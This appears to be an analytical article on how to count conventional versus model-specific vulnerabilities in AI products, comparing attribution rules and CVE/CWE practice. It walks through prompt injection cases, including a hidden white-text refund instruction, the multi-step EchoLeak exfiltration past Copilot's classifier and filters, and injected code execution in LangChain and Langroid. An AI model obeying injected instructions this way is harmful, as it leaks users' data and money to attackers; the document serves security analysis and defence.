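# Measuring the share of conventional versus model-specific vulnerabilities in AI products

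## What is being counted

An AI product is software that relies on a machine-learning model, and it includes the interface, servers, data stores, tools and supporting libraries. In many products, the model is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text that the surrounding software displays, stores or acts on. An attacker can try to make the model misbehave or can attack the surrounding software with methods that have worked against websites for decades. Security practitioners often say that ordinary software bugs, rather than model failures, account for most vulnerabilities and breaches in AI products.

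The claim that security weaknesses in AI products are mostly conventional comes in several versions. The Missing Link, a security firm, writes that in many tests of AI systems "the largest attack surface isn't the model, it's the API calling it". (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at Cequence Security, said in Security Magazine that "the majority" of leaks of sensitive information at leading AI companies "stem from traditional weaknesses". His examples are misconfigured systems, unpatched dependencies and keys left in developers' code repositories. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that most vulnerabilities that look LLM-related are conventional weaknesses, which an attacker can often exploit without the model running.

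These statements are about different things. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try something, not the number of flaws in them. Barr was describing secrets leaked from companies, some through repositories that aren't part of any product. Ma and colleagues were describing published vulnerability records for open-source software. All of these statements could be true even if the model is the weakest part of a particular product.

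Other specialists emphasise flaws in the model itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written application runs them. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the attacker's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. Prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions, has no such remedy, because an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C concludes that the flaw may "never be properly mitigated in the same way" and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning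 a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into using.

That argument is about how hard a flaw is to remove and how much damage it can do. It contains no estimate of how common the flaw is, so it does not contradict the claim that ordinary bugs are more numerous.

### A customer-service assistant

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service assistant built on an LLM. A customer logs in on the website and types a question. The server checks the login, retrieves the conversation so far and searches a document store that holds the retailer's policies and letters and receipts uploaded by customers. It joins all of this into one prompt and sends it to the LLM. The model's reply is either text, which the customer's browser displays, or a request to use the refund tool, a small program with permission to pay money back. The product also depends on the libraries that load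 the model file and run the model, and on the cloud accounts through which the retailer rents the machines.

The model is only one part of an AI product. YesWeHack, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, points out in *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 1* (2026) that the web applications, login systems and data pipelines around AI still use traditional technology. Adding an AI feature often means adding more of that technology, such as new API addresses, data flows and outside dependencies.

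A conventional flaw is a weakness known from ordinary software that an attacker can exploit without relying on the model's behaviour. For example, the assistant's server might retrieve old conversations by number, checking that the user has logged in but not that the conversation belongs to them. An attacker could then change 5107 to 5108 in the request and read a stranger's chat, even with the model switched off. YesWeHack lists this flaw among those that researchers have reported in its AI programmes.

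An AI-component flaw is also an ordinary weakness, but in a part found only in AI software, such as the code that loads model files. Some file formats can carry instructions that run when a program unpacks the file. If the retailer's engineers download a model file that an attacker has prepared, the attacker's code runs on the server when the file loads. Ma and colleagues describe a real case in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library, where a crafted file in one format could execute arbitrary code before the model produced any text.

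A model-specific flaw requires the model to process input that an attacker has influenced and respond in a harmful way. In the retailer's case, a customer uploads a complaint letter with a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant that a manager has approved a full refund. The model reads the line as an instruction and calls the refund tool, which issues the refund. The login and the tool both worked as designed. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside content the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. David C points out that once a model can call tools, a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker those tools.

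A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a customer might get a retailer's AI assistant to write abusive verse about the retailer. Such a jailbreak doesn't take anyone else's data or money, so companies disagree about whether jailbreaks are security vulnerabilities.

Some real attacks fall into both categories. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a customer-service chatbot in which researchers combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker's code run in someone else's browser. Such an attack needs both flaws, so how it is counted depends on the analyst's rule for assigning the cause.

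### How flaws get their labels

Much of the evidence about flaws in AI products comes from penetration tests and bug bounties. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to look for exploitable flaws in a system for a limited time. In a bug bounty, it invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays for valid reports within a published scope. The findings usually go to the company first, and many are never shared more widely.

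A published vulnerability may receive a CVE, a public identifier with a record attached. The record usually includes a label from CWE, a standard catalogue of weakness types, and often a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated under a system called CVSS. The loading flaw in Transformers, for example, is CVE-2024-11394, and its label is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. Security teams designed these tools for conventional software, and they fit AI imperfectly. According to YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* (2026), the impact of some AI findings does not fit neatly into CVSS-based frameworks. The same kind of injection may only produce an off-topic answer in one product but let an attacker steal a customer database in another.

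OWASP, a non-profit security community, publishes the LLM Top 10, a ranked list of ten risk categories for LLM applications. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition. SC Media lists sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The list also includes supply chain risks, which can cover many conventional flaws and flaws in AI components, so a flaw that fits an OWASP category is not necessarily model-specific.

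The share of vulnerabilities counted as model-specific can depend on the classification scheme. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mention LLM-related components. The advisories showed no new type of weakness specific to LLMs when classified by CWE, only familiar ones such as code injection. But 18 of a sample of 100 were prompt injection under the OWASP categories. Both results are correct because a CWE label identifies the mistake in the code, while an OWASP category identifies how an attacker reaches it, and one advisory can have both.

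### Units and denominators

The popular claim that "most vulnerabilities are conventional" describes a share without specifying its unit (what counts as one vulnerability), numerator (how many are conventional) or denominator (how many there are in total).

The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured share of model-specific vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues collected and manually reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. They judged that 116 were related to LLM software and that 41 of those needed an LLM to take part in the attack. Those 41 are 1.4% of all the vulnerabilities collected but 35% of the LLM-related ones. A writer could therefore make model-specific flaws look negligible or serious by choosing which percentage to cite, without misquoting the study.

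The unit of counting also matters. According to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026), the cloud-security company Orca found that 81.2% of companies running AI packages had at least one known vulnerability. Because this figure counts companies, a firm with one minor flaw counts the same as a firm with a thousand. The percentage would also be the same whether all of the flaws were conventional or none were.

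Counting flaws also gives each one the same weight, regardless of severity. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 51.2% of the flaws that needed an LLM were rated critical, the highest severity, a larger proportion than in any of the comparison sets of other vulnerabilities. A type of flaw that makes up a small share of the total may therefore make up a larger share of the serious flaws.

### Five quantities

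Even with a fixed unit of counting, "vulnerabilities and breaches" covers at least five quantities: the flaws present in a product, those someone has found, those someone has disclosed publicly, those attackers have exploited, and the harm that followed. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these quantities might differ over one year in the retailer's assistant.

| Quantity | Conventional | AI-component | Model-specific | Conventional share |
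|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Flaws found | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Flaws disclosed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Flaws exploited | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Harm done | 40 private chats read | none | $900 in false refunds | no common unit |

Ordinary events can produce these figures. Penetration testers found five of the flaws, and the retailer fixed them without disclosing them, since no other company runs its website code. The flaw in the model-file loader was in a shared library. An outside researcher reported it, and the library's maintainers published a CVE. Attackers used the two flaws they could profit from. If an analyst classifies the loader flaw as "conventional", as many do, the conventional share of disclosed flaws rises from 0% to 100%.

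Nobody can directly observe all the flaws in a product. The nearest substitute is to scan running systems for publicly known flaws, which gives a different result from counting the public records. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 disclosed vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects, then measured 63,243 LLM services on the open internet and found that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. A flaw in a popular project can appear in thousands of services, while one in an obscure project may appear in none, so the mix of flaws in the records need not match the mix in running systems. A scan for known flaws will also miss any that nobody has reported, such as a weakness in how a company connected its assistant to its own refund tool.

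A count of flaws found can include flaws that caused no reported harm. In December 2025, CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reported on a test of the train operator's customer-service chatbot by the security firm Pen Test Partners. The tester found four flaws, all rooted in familiar web and API weaknesses. One was that the chatbot validated only the most recent messages, so an attacker could rewrite earlier ones to carry a malicious prompt, as TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* explains. But Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, and the company said customers were never at risk.

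The OECD's entry on the Lenovo chatbot shows how easily a vulnerability can be counted as an attack. The entry is in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and its machine-written summary calls the case an incident. But the summary describes researchers discovering flaws that could have let an attacker steal session cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in), followed by a patch. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries as attacks will include this one.

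Evidence about exploitation also has limits. *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026*, from Wiz, another cloud-security company, attributes roughly 80% of documented cloud intrusions in 2025 to well-known weaknesses such as exposed secrets and misconfigurations. This figure is more informative than a list of flaws that attackers may never have used, because it measures how they got in. But its denominator is all cloud intrusions, whether or not the victim had an AI product. It would apply to the retailer's assistant only if attackers treated AI products much as they treat everything else in the cloud, which may be true but isn't something the 80% figure can show.

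OWASP ran into the same difficulty with its 2026 list. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time, ReversingLabs reports, the project also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. A practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but on raw incident counts it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database.

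That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection, or if victims recorded the results under another heading, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the count alone. Every source of evidence on this question has this kind of selection bias, in which some flaws are more likely than others to enter the dataset. The records also document different kinds of events. An entry in a vulnerability database documents a disclosed flaw, whether or not anyone exploited it, while an entry in a harm database may involve no attacker at all. Misinformation, for example, ranked higher in OWASP's incident data than in the vote, and a model can produce misinformation by getting an answer wrong. Such an error may do real damage, but it should not be counted as either a conventional or a model-specific vulnerability.

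## Assigning a cause when an attack needs both a model failure and an ordinary flaw

The attack on Lenovo's chatbot is a mixed chain, meaning that it needs both a model failure (prompt injection) and a conventional flaw (cross-site scripting). Anyone who has to classify it as one or the other must decide which was the cause.

### Three rules

One way to assign a cause is by the error that developers fixed, which is mostly how CWE labels work. Under this weakness rule, if Lenovo's engineers stopped the page from running code found in the model's replies, the flaw was cross-site scripting and counts as conventional.

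The entry rule classifies a flaw by how the attacker's input got in. If the input arrived as text for the model to read, in a chat message or an uploaded letter, the flaw counts as model-specific. If it arrived as a tampered web request, the flaw counts as conventional. An attack that needs both kinds of flaw can begin with either one. At Eurostar, an ordinary validation error let the malicious prompt in, so an analyst who applies the rule strictly would classify the attack as conventional.

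To apply the necessity rule, an analyst imagines the same product and attacker input with a model that behaves correctly. If the attack would then fail, the model failure was necessary. The analyst tests the ordinary flaw the same way, imagining it repaired and the model unchanged. A mixed chain fails in both tests, so an analyst who tests only the model will count every mixed chain as model-specific, and one who tests only the code will count them all as conventional.

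### LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities

Ma and colleagues turned the necessity rule into a working definition. They call a flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if the action of an LLM triggers it, so that nobody can exploit it without involving the model. Security researchers usually describe an exploit as a path that starts with input the attacker controls, passes through the program's logic and ends at a sensitive operation, such as running a command. Ma and colleagues look for the model on that path, and they distinguish three forms of involvement:

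- The model generates something that another program executes, such as code, a formula or a database query.
- The model makes a decision, such as which tool to call or what values to give it, and the software carries out the decision with its own privileges. The retailer's false refund belongs here.
- Other software handles the model's output unsafely when it displays the output or breaks it into parts. The example in the paper is a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models, in the code that reads the model's requests to use tools.

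Flaws in LLM-related software that don't meet the definition are "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities. One example is a bug in the chat interface Open WebUI that lets an attacker use ordinary API requests to write files to places they shouldn't be able to reach.

To apply the definition, five reviewers identified the attacker's entry point in each case, reconstructed the path to the sensitive operation and judged whether the model was a required step. When they had too little evidence to decide, they left the case out of the LLM-in-the-loop group. This rule is cautious, but it undercounts model-specific flaws that are poorly documented.

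The definition also differs slightly from the thought experiment in that it requires the model to be involved, but not to misbehave. Suppose a user asks a model to write some code, the model writes exactly that, and the surrounding program runs it on the company's server. It is hard to call this a model failure, because a coding assistant that refused such requests would be useless. Ma and colleagues avoid having to define correct behaviour, which makes their rule easier to apply consistently, but the rule then includes cases in which the model did little more than pass text along.

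### LLMMathChain and Langroid

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on LLMs. Its LLMMathChain component let users ask math questions in ordinary language. The model translated the question into Python code, and the component ran the code and returned the answer. An attacker could type a request that made the model output code of the attacker's choosing, and the component would run it.

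Under the weakness rule this is a conventional flaw, because the program executed untrusted text. It is model-specific under the entry rule, because the attack arrived as a question to the model, and under the necessity rule, because the code reached the interpreter only through the model's answer. The official record contains both readings. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) uses the phrase "prompt injection attacks", while the weakness label is CWE-74, a general injection category that long predates LLMs.

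NVIDIA's security testers were among several parties who found the flaw independently. Their post *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* calls prompt injection the "core issue", but its advice is mostly about the surrounding code: treat all model output as potentially malicious, check it before another program uses it, and give that program as few privileges as possible. A separate NVIDIA post on common findings from its tests lists executing LLM-generated code among the most serious and recurring problems. The team describes the cause by how the attack enters and the remedy by the weakness it exploits, and these two descriptions are compatible.

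The choice of rule can also change how many flaws are counted. NVIDIA found the same pattern in two other LangChain components. One let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose, and the other let an attacker run database commands. Each received its own CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) covers a later LangChain version in which an attacker could run code through the evaluation function of numexpr, a library for numerical calculations. The security company Miggo traces this flaw to LLMMathChain as well, because the component passed its mathematical expressions to the unsafe function. Classified by weakness, these are four errors in four places, but an analyst interested in how attackers got in could count them as one problem.

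Langroid, another framework for LLM applications, had a very similar flaw. One of its agents answered questions about documents by writing a query plan, and one field of the plan held a calculation. As Ma and colleagues explain, an attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression in that field. Langroid then evaluated the expression with pandas, a data-analysis library, and this could run the attacker's commands on the host computer.

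All three rules give the same answers for Langroid as for LLMMathChain, but the CVE records differ. NIST's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* labels the Langroid flaw as code injection, and its description doesn't contain the words "prompt injection", so an analyst who searched CVE descriptions for that phrase would find LLMMathChain and miss Langroid. Version 0.53.15 addresses the flaw in ordinary code, by cleaning the input to the evaluating function by default. According to NIST's description, this handles "the most common attack vectors", and the developers also put warnings in the documentation, which suggests that they didn't think the change blocked every attack.

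### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The outsider's email carried instructions written to look like a normal business request, and a classifier that Microsoft had trained on injection attempts let it through.
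2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer.
3. Copilot had a filter to remove links to outside sites, but the filter missed one way of writing them.
4. The employee's screen automatically loaded the address as an image. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attacker got round it through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request.

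The details then reached the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before anyone published it, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

The entry rule is easy to apply here, since the attack came in as text for the model. The necessity rule is nearly as easy, because a model that ignored instructions in a stranger's email would not have leaked anything. The weakness rule is harder, because there were several weaknesses. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to both OWASP's list for LLM applications and its older list for web applications. For instance, they class the misuse of the Teams service as insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure on the LLM list, and as server-side request forgery, a long-established flaw, on the web list.

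Outsiders can't determine the cause by reading the repaired code, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's machines. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip such links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and an option that keeps Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Those changes limit what the model reads and what its answers can do. They don't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data, so an analyst who classifies the attack by what was repaired would probably call EchoLeak conventional.

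The official label has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the type as CWE-77, command injection. The newer version in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists CWE-74, the same general label as LLMMathChain. The severity scores also differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because Microsoft's scorers judged that the attack crossed from one component's area of authority into another's and the database's scorers did not.

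Which flaws count as necessary also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. The link filter's mistake was enough for a version of the attack in which the employee had to click a link. Only the version without a click needed the automatic image loading and the Teams service. An analyst who records the outcome as "data theft" will therefore find fewer necessary flaws than one who records it as "data theft without a click".

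Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, places the case in a broader pattern, where the danger arises when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Two of those three are ordinary and often intentional features of an office product.

### A flaw in an AI library that needs no model output

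CVE-2024-11394, a model-file flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, is a useful control because no model is running during the attack, so a better-behaved model would not prevent it. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024), the victim has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page, and the error is in how the library checks the file's contents.

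| Case | By weakness | By entry | Was the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMathChain | Conventional: runs untrusted code | Model: typed question | Yes |
| Langroid | Conventional: evaluates an untrusted expression | Model: input to the agent | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Probably conventional: link and image handling | Model: incoming email | Yes |
| Transformers | AI-component: unsafe file loading | File loader | No |

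In the last row, the attacker's input was a model file, which the loader read the way a word processor reads a document. The entry rule should not count this as "entry through the model" just because the file has "model" in its name. Doing so would classify a conventional flaw as model-specific.

### One hundred reports

An invented set of 100 vulnerability reports illustrates the effect of the rules. In 70 of them the attack needed only a conventional flaw, in 10 only a model failure, and in 20 both. In all 20 mixed cases, the attacker's text reached the model directly, and developers stopped the attack by fixing ordinary code.

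| Method | Model-specific | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 10% | 90% |
| Entry | 30% | 70% |
| Necessity | 30% | 90% |
| Equal split of mixed cases | 20% | 80% |

The model-specific share triples from the top row to the third, although the reports are the same. In the necessity row, 30 attacks needed a model failure and 90 needed a conventional flaw. The shares add up to 120% because the 20 mixed reports count toward both. Quoting only the 30% may lead readers to think that the conventional share is 70%. The entry figure would fall to 25% if five of the 20 mixed chains began with an ordinary error, as the one at Eurostar did.

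If *m* is the share of model-only reports and *x* the share of mixed ones, the model-specific share is *m* by weakness, *m* + *x* by necessity and *m* + *x*/2 with an equal split. These results differ by at most *x*, so the choice of rule hardly matters when a dataset has very few mixed reports, but it can decide whether conventional or model-specific vulnerabilities are the majority when most reports are mixed.

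### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides a formal argument for an equal split. It divides a joint result among its contributors by averaging how much each one adds on joining, across every possible order of joining.

Here the contributors are the model failure and the ordinary flaw, and the result is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever contributor is added first adds 0, because neither is enough alone, and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets (0 + 1)/2, or one half. Twenty mixed reports therefore add ten to each category, and the model-specific total is 10 + 10 = 20.

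A score of one half for each flaw doesn't show whether the attacker needs both flaws or only one. If either flaw is enough, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each still gets one half when averaged over the two orders. But the company then has to repair both flaws to stop the attack, whereas repairing one is enough if the attacker needs both.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain. The version of EchoLeak that required a click can be counted as two parts, the model's compliance and the faulty link filter, so the model gets one half. The version without a click also needed automatic image loading and the Teams service, so each of the four parts gets a quarter. The more dangerous version would then count as less model-specific simply because it used more ordinary parts. If all 20 mixed reports in the example had three ordinary parts each, the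 model-specific share would fall from 20% to 15%.

A 20% share for model failures can come from very different sets of reports. Out of 100 reports, it could be 20 attacks that needed only a model failure, or 40 mixed chains each counted as half. Fixing the conventional flaws would stop all 40 mixed chains but none of the 20 model-only attacks.

### Is prompt injection only a delivery route?

The best argument for the weakness rule comes from Thacker (2025), a bug bounty hunter. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker argues that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do after an injection. The figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a count. Thacker gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's email. A malicious message might make it leak a summary through an automatically loaded image, an email it sends or a web page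 it visits. The injection is much the same each time, but each leak needs a different repair. Developers can restrict which images load, require the user's approval before mail goes out, or stop the assistant from visiting addresses that the user didn't supply.

This affects how companies handle reports. Thacker complains that some programme managers see "prompt injection" in two reports and close one as a duplicate, even though fixing the first flaw would leave the second open. A bounty programme that counted by entry would record one flaw when its developers had three fixes to make.

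Other evidence is consistent with prompt injection being one step in a longer attack. Shifat and colleagues labeled 18 advisories as prompt injection. They also labeled ten of these as improper output handling, meaning that software used the model's output without checking it, and ten as excessive agency. Seven had all three labels.

The weakness rule also directs developers to the code that needs fixing. Ma and colleagues describe a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects LLMs to data, in which the model wrote database queries and the software ran them unchecked, so an attacker could create files on the server. An automated repair tool tried to block dangerous words in the queries, but its fix also rejected harmless queries containing a word like "attach". The human developers instead used the database's own permission system to forbid the dangerous action, which works however the attacker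 manipulates the model. Ma and colleagues test repairs without running a live model, by feeding fixed malicious outputs to the surrounding code and checking whether it stops them.

Thacker accepts an exception. Suppose a company uses an AI analyst to read security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the analyst ignore a real intrusion. The harm is the wrong judgement, so blocking an image or requiring approval for an email would not prevent it. The only sure safeguard would be for a person to review everything, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. This is a model-specific flaw under every rule.

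Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied the next day that a weakness is still a vulnerability even if its owner has to live with it. The Pope, for example, has to walk among crowds, but being close to thousands of strangers is still a vulnerability. Miessler adds that SQL injection also arises from confusing data with instructions, yet it has its own CWE number and nobody dismisses it as merely a route for attacks. Miessler concedes that a bounty report should demonstrate an attack and its impact.

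The comparison with SQL injection is helpful mainly because the two flaws differ in where developers can repair them. A developer repairs SQL injection where the attacker's text enters the query, so the entry rule and the weakness rule lead to the same line of code. Prompt injection may never have such a repair, as David C argues, so developers have to limit what the model's output can do. David C passes on a suggestion that when a model reads material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger.

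That is close to what Thacker recommends. The two disagree much more about what to call the problem than about what to do about it.

The name matters for counting, though. Thacker's argument shows that the ordinary flaw was necessary in most cases, but not that the model failure was unnecessary. By the same logic, one could call the ordinary flaw a mere outlet, since a model that ignored the attacker would also have stopped the attack. The difference is that developers know how to repair only the ordinary flaw. The weakness rule is therefore biased against model failures, because it labels an attack by what gets repaired, and developers have to repair something else when a flaw has no known fix. LangChain's four CVEs would count as four conventional errors and no model failures, even though an attacker used the model to reach every one.

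The necessity rule is better for judging what the model added to the risk. A retailer deciding whether to replace a web form with an assistant would want to know that 30 of 100 reported attacks could not have happened without a model. That figure leaves out conventional flaws in the new API addresses and data stores that an assistant usually brings, because the rule attributes those flaws to the code rather than the model. The entry rule has a narrower use in monitoring, where it helps a security team identify which inputs to log and watch, including letters and emails that people rarely think of as input to a program.

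### Three columns

No single percentage can serve all these purposes, so people who publish figures on AI vulnerabilities should report three numbers: conventional only, mixed and model only. For the invented set, these are 70, 20 and 10. Readers can calculate every percentage in the table from these numbers, except an entry figure for chains that start with an ordinary error. They can't recover the three numbers from a single percentage.

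The columns also show how many attacks each kind of fix could stop. Repairing conventional flaws could stop the 90 attacks in the first two columns, while a perfectly reliable model would stop the 30 in the last two. Ten attacks would remain after every conventional repair, and a company would have to accept them, add human review or take the model out of the decision.

To fill in the columns, an analyst asks whether each attack would fail with a well-behaved model and whether it would fail with the ordinary flaw repaired. LLMMathChain, Langroid and EchoLeak are mixed. The Transformers flaw goes under conventional only, preferably with a separate subtotal for AI components, and the misled log analyst goes under model only. It would help to state the outcome in each case, because the answer for EchoLeak depends so much on the click, and to list unclear cases separately rather than in a default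 column.

Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's security advisories have no field to record whether an LLM was involved, so someone has to read each advisory and reconstruct the attack to assign a cause.

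## CVE and CWE records for AI software

A flaw appears in a count of CVEs only after someone decides that it deserves a public record and someone chooses its CWE label. The rules and habits that guide these decisions therefore affect the measured share of model-specific flaws.

### From report to record

Strands Agents Tools is an Amazon library for AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. One of the library's tools reads settings from the host computer and normally masks secrets such as cloud credentials. In October 2026 Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could turn off the masking. CWE lists this record, among others, under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, and it shows how such weaknesses are usually exploited.

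Amazon made the first decision because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to issue identifiers for a defined set of products. Other authorities include open-source projects, security researchers, government response teams and bug bounty companies. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the authority whose set of products fits best, often the supplier. That authority should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and if the flaw is public or soon will be. Amazon reserved the identifier on 22 October and published the record six days later, advising users to upgrade to version 0.8.6.

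A supplier's refusal to assign a CVE identifier isn't always final. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to assign the identifier. If the flaw isn't public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who found it has to go through a dispute procedure.

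The authority that issues the CVE identifier also writes the record. The record must state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a CWE label, and may include several labels. Amazon chose CWE-1427, the label for LLM prompting. A week later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment, which listed no known exploitation.

The CVE system is under strain. At an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants said the number of reports they receive had grown tenfold or more, largely because AI tools now find flaws so easily. They also described backlogs in publishing CVEs. Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. AI companies' role in the system is also still changing. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine,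 2026) reports that CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in it.

### Flaws that seldom get a CVE

The CVE rules don't exclude AI products or hosted services. A numbering authority must not decide whether to assign a CVE ID solely on the type of technology, and the rules give cloud, AI and machine learning as examples. If all the affected products exist only as hosted services, the record must carry a tag for this. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, received a CVE ID even though only Microsoft could fix it.

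But a hosted provider has less reason to publish flaws. CVE numbering authorities should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier have to act on it. When a provider repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so usually the only remaining reason to disclose is significant harm, and the provider often judges the harm itself. Authorities also must not assign identifiers to flaws they don't intend to disclose, unless the flaws are public or about to be.

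Secrecy of this kind hides both conventional and model-specific flaws. It distorts the measured share only if hosted products have a different mix of flaws from downloadable software, and such a difference seems likely. Downloadable AI software includes many model loaders and servers for running models, where ordinary coding errors matter most, while many finished assistants, connected to customers' data and tools, run as hosted services.

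Authorities should assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists, and about a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected from GitHub had no fix at the time. But a CVE for a hosted model would be of little practical use to security teams. They use CVEs largely by comparing the versions they have installed with the versions listed as affected, and the provider of a hosted model can retrain it or change its instructions without releasing a version that customers can check.

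Model behaviour is the hardest case to classify. Under the CVE rules, behaviour with no security impact, such as a jailbroken assistant writing abusive verse, should not be treated as a vulnerability. Nor should the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. In EchoLeak, the email's success in getting past Microsoft's injection classifier would probably not have qualified for a CVE alone. The link filter's failure to recognise one way of writing links is a better candidate, because it is a specific error in the code.

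An AI working group formed by the CVE Program in August 2024 has been developing more detailed guidance. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* describes one of the group's early conclusions, that a prompt injection that merely bypasses detection should generally not get a CVE, while one that exposes personal data or produces another classic security weakness can. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVEs for AI systems, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues in a post about CVEs for AI models that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE.

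If authorities issue CVEs mainly for errors in applications, most CVEs will concern applications, however common flaws in models are. That may be a sensible way to run a catalogue, but it makes the catalogue poor evidence about where flaws arise.

Another rule could greatly change the count of prompt injections. When many products are vulnerable because they use the same functionality, each gets its own CVE if there was a secure way to use it, but a single CVE must cover them all if there wasn't. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, and someone who agrees could argue that this rule calls for one CVE in total. But if developers can use an LLM securely by limiting what its output can do, the rule calls for a separate CVE for every application that doesn't limit it. In practice, authorities issue separate CVEs.

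The authorities that issue CVEs don't all set the same threshold. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck issued a CVE for the monitoring product OpsTree REMS because a logged-in user could get its assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The record has a medium severity score, but other authorities might have seen no security impact.

### CWE labels for prompts and outputs

CWE has had entries designed for LLM software since 2024. In July of that year it added CWE-1426, which covers failure to validate AI-generated output, according to Cisco. In November it added CWE-1427, which covers prompts built so that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions (CWE, 2024). An entry on insecure settings for generative models followed in September 2025 (CWE, 2025). In April 2026 CWE added a view that groups weaknesses related to AI products, according to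 its *News & Events* (2026). By October the full catalogue held 956 weaknesses.

Authorities rarely use the prompting label, CWE-1427. In mid-November 2026 its public listing had 29 CVE records, although authorities publish tens of thousands of CVEs a year. An early example in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, from February 2025, is a GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue through prompt injection.

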